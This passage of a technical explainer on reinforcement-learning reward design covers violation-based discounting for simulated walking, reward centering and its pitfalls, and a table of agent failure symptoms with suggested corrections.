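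They used this method to train simulated humans to walk, with limits on speed, joint torque, muscle use and the force of each footfall. On the largest model, which has 90 muscles, the gait matched human measurements for 62.9% of the walking cycle, compared with 64.6% for an existing method that adjusts the weight given to effort during training. The new method reached its best result after 21 million steps and the older one after 90 million. Each result comes from three training runs. The experiment did not compare gradual with abrupt endings, so it shows that the method can work but not how much gradual endings contribute.

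The reward in these experiments was 1 minus effort, and the constant 1 acts as a living reward. Milosevic and colleagues prove that adding a constant to the reward adds that constant times the probability of survival to the objective (after rescaling by 1 − γ). They use this to make the agent avoid violations. The constant also creates an incentive to stand still, since standing takes little effort. The limits on the gait prevent this, and without them the optimal behaviour would have involved no walking.

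The method assumes that rewards are never negative. If the agent expects a future return of −50, a factor of 0.82 raises it to −41, so the agent can avoid part of the expected loss by breaking a limit. Safety Gymnasium, a set of test tasks for safe behaviour, has both positive and negative rewards, so Milosevic and colleagues had to add a positive constant to them before applying the method.

It cannot enforce a limit on total violations either. Suppose one policy's violations always total about 3.5, while another's total zero in half of its episodes and 1,000 in the other half. At λ = 0.2, ignoring discounting, each policy has a probability of about 0.5 of surviving the episode, although their average totals are 3.5 and 500. On CarButton, a Safety Gymnasium task with a limit on total cost, agents trained at fixed strictness settings either exceeded the limit or earned very little reward.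 Milosevic and colleagues also state that the method discourages unsafe actions without forbidding them, so a robot that must never take a certain action needs a separate safeguard.

### Subtracting the average reward

In a continuing task, a large average reward gives every state a large shared value, which hides the small differences between actions. Reward centering removes that shared value by keeping a running estimate r̄ of the average reward and moving the value estimates towards r − r̄ + γV(s′). This lowers every value by r̄/(1 − γ), so the values settle around zero and the differences between actions stay the same. The estimate need not be exact, because an error only leaves part of the shared value in place.

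If the agent can end the episode, subtracting the average reward can change the best policy, as any constant shift can. Suppose a walking robot receives 1 per step on flat ground and 0.6 per step on a hill that takes 100 steps to climb, after which the ground stays flat. At γ = 0.99, continuing from the foot of the hill is worth about 75, while falling ends the episode and is worth 0. If the running average is 1, subtracting it leaves −0.4 per step on the hill and 0 afterwards. Continuing is then worth about −25, so the best policy is to fall at the foot of the hill. Subtracting the average can also remove a useful step penalty. An agent that receives −1 on every step until it reaches the goal has an average reward of −1, so after subtraction it receives 0 on every step and is no longer rewarded for reaching the goal sooner.

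Kobayashi considers using an estimate of the average reward as an offset, but objects that a poor estimate would leave a bias. An accurate estimate can also cause problems, as the hill example shows. He also cites the theory of reward shaping to support the view that an offset leaves the optimal policy unchanged, but that theory applies only if the potential is zero at every ending. Müller and Kudenko make the same criticism of an earlier paper by Sun and colleagues, which shifted all rewards by a constant to control exploration.

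The theory also implies a correction, in which an algorithm that subtracts r̄ from each ordinary step should subtract r̄/(1 − γ) from the last one. For the walking robot, this would subtract 100 for a fall and restore the gap of 75 between carrying on and falling. The ranking is exact if every step uses the same r̄. While the estimate of r̄ is still changing, an increase from 1.00 to 1.05 raises the final subtraction from 100 to 105, and values learned under the old subtraction are temporarily wrong. Large penalties at every ending, good or bad, can also steer an agent away from the goal early in training.

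### Corrections by symptom

Most of these symptoms have more than one possible cause, so a designer should compare returns by hand before choosing a correction.

| Symptom | Likely cause | Correction | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fails early | Failure stops the step penalty | Charge failures for the remaining steps | Agent gambles if the charge is low and refuses to act if it is high |
| Does nothing until the limit | Inaction is free, or failure costs too much | Rank unfinished episodes below finished ones, or start with a small failure penalty | No credit for near misses |
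| Delays finishing | Living reward stops at the goal | Remove the living reward or raise the value of success | Early failure if the remaining rewards are mostly negative |
| Circles to collect hints | Hints do not cancel around a loop | Potential-based hints, with zero potential at true ends | Misleading hints early in training |
| Acts as if a training limit were real | Algorithm treats truncation as termination | Bootstrap at truncation | Poor estimates for states beyond the limit |
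| Ignores a large, late outcome | The algorithm's discount factor is too low | Raise it towards the task's own | Less stable learning |
| Often breaks operating limits | Violations cost too little | Shorten the future in proportion to each violation | No firm guarantee, and an incentive to violate if future reward is negative |
| Learns slowly in a continuing task | Large average reward hides small differences | Reward centering | Early failure or delay if the agent can end the episode |
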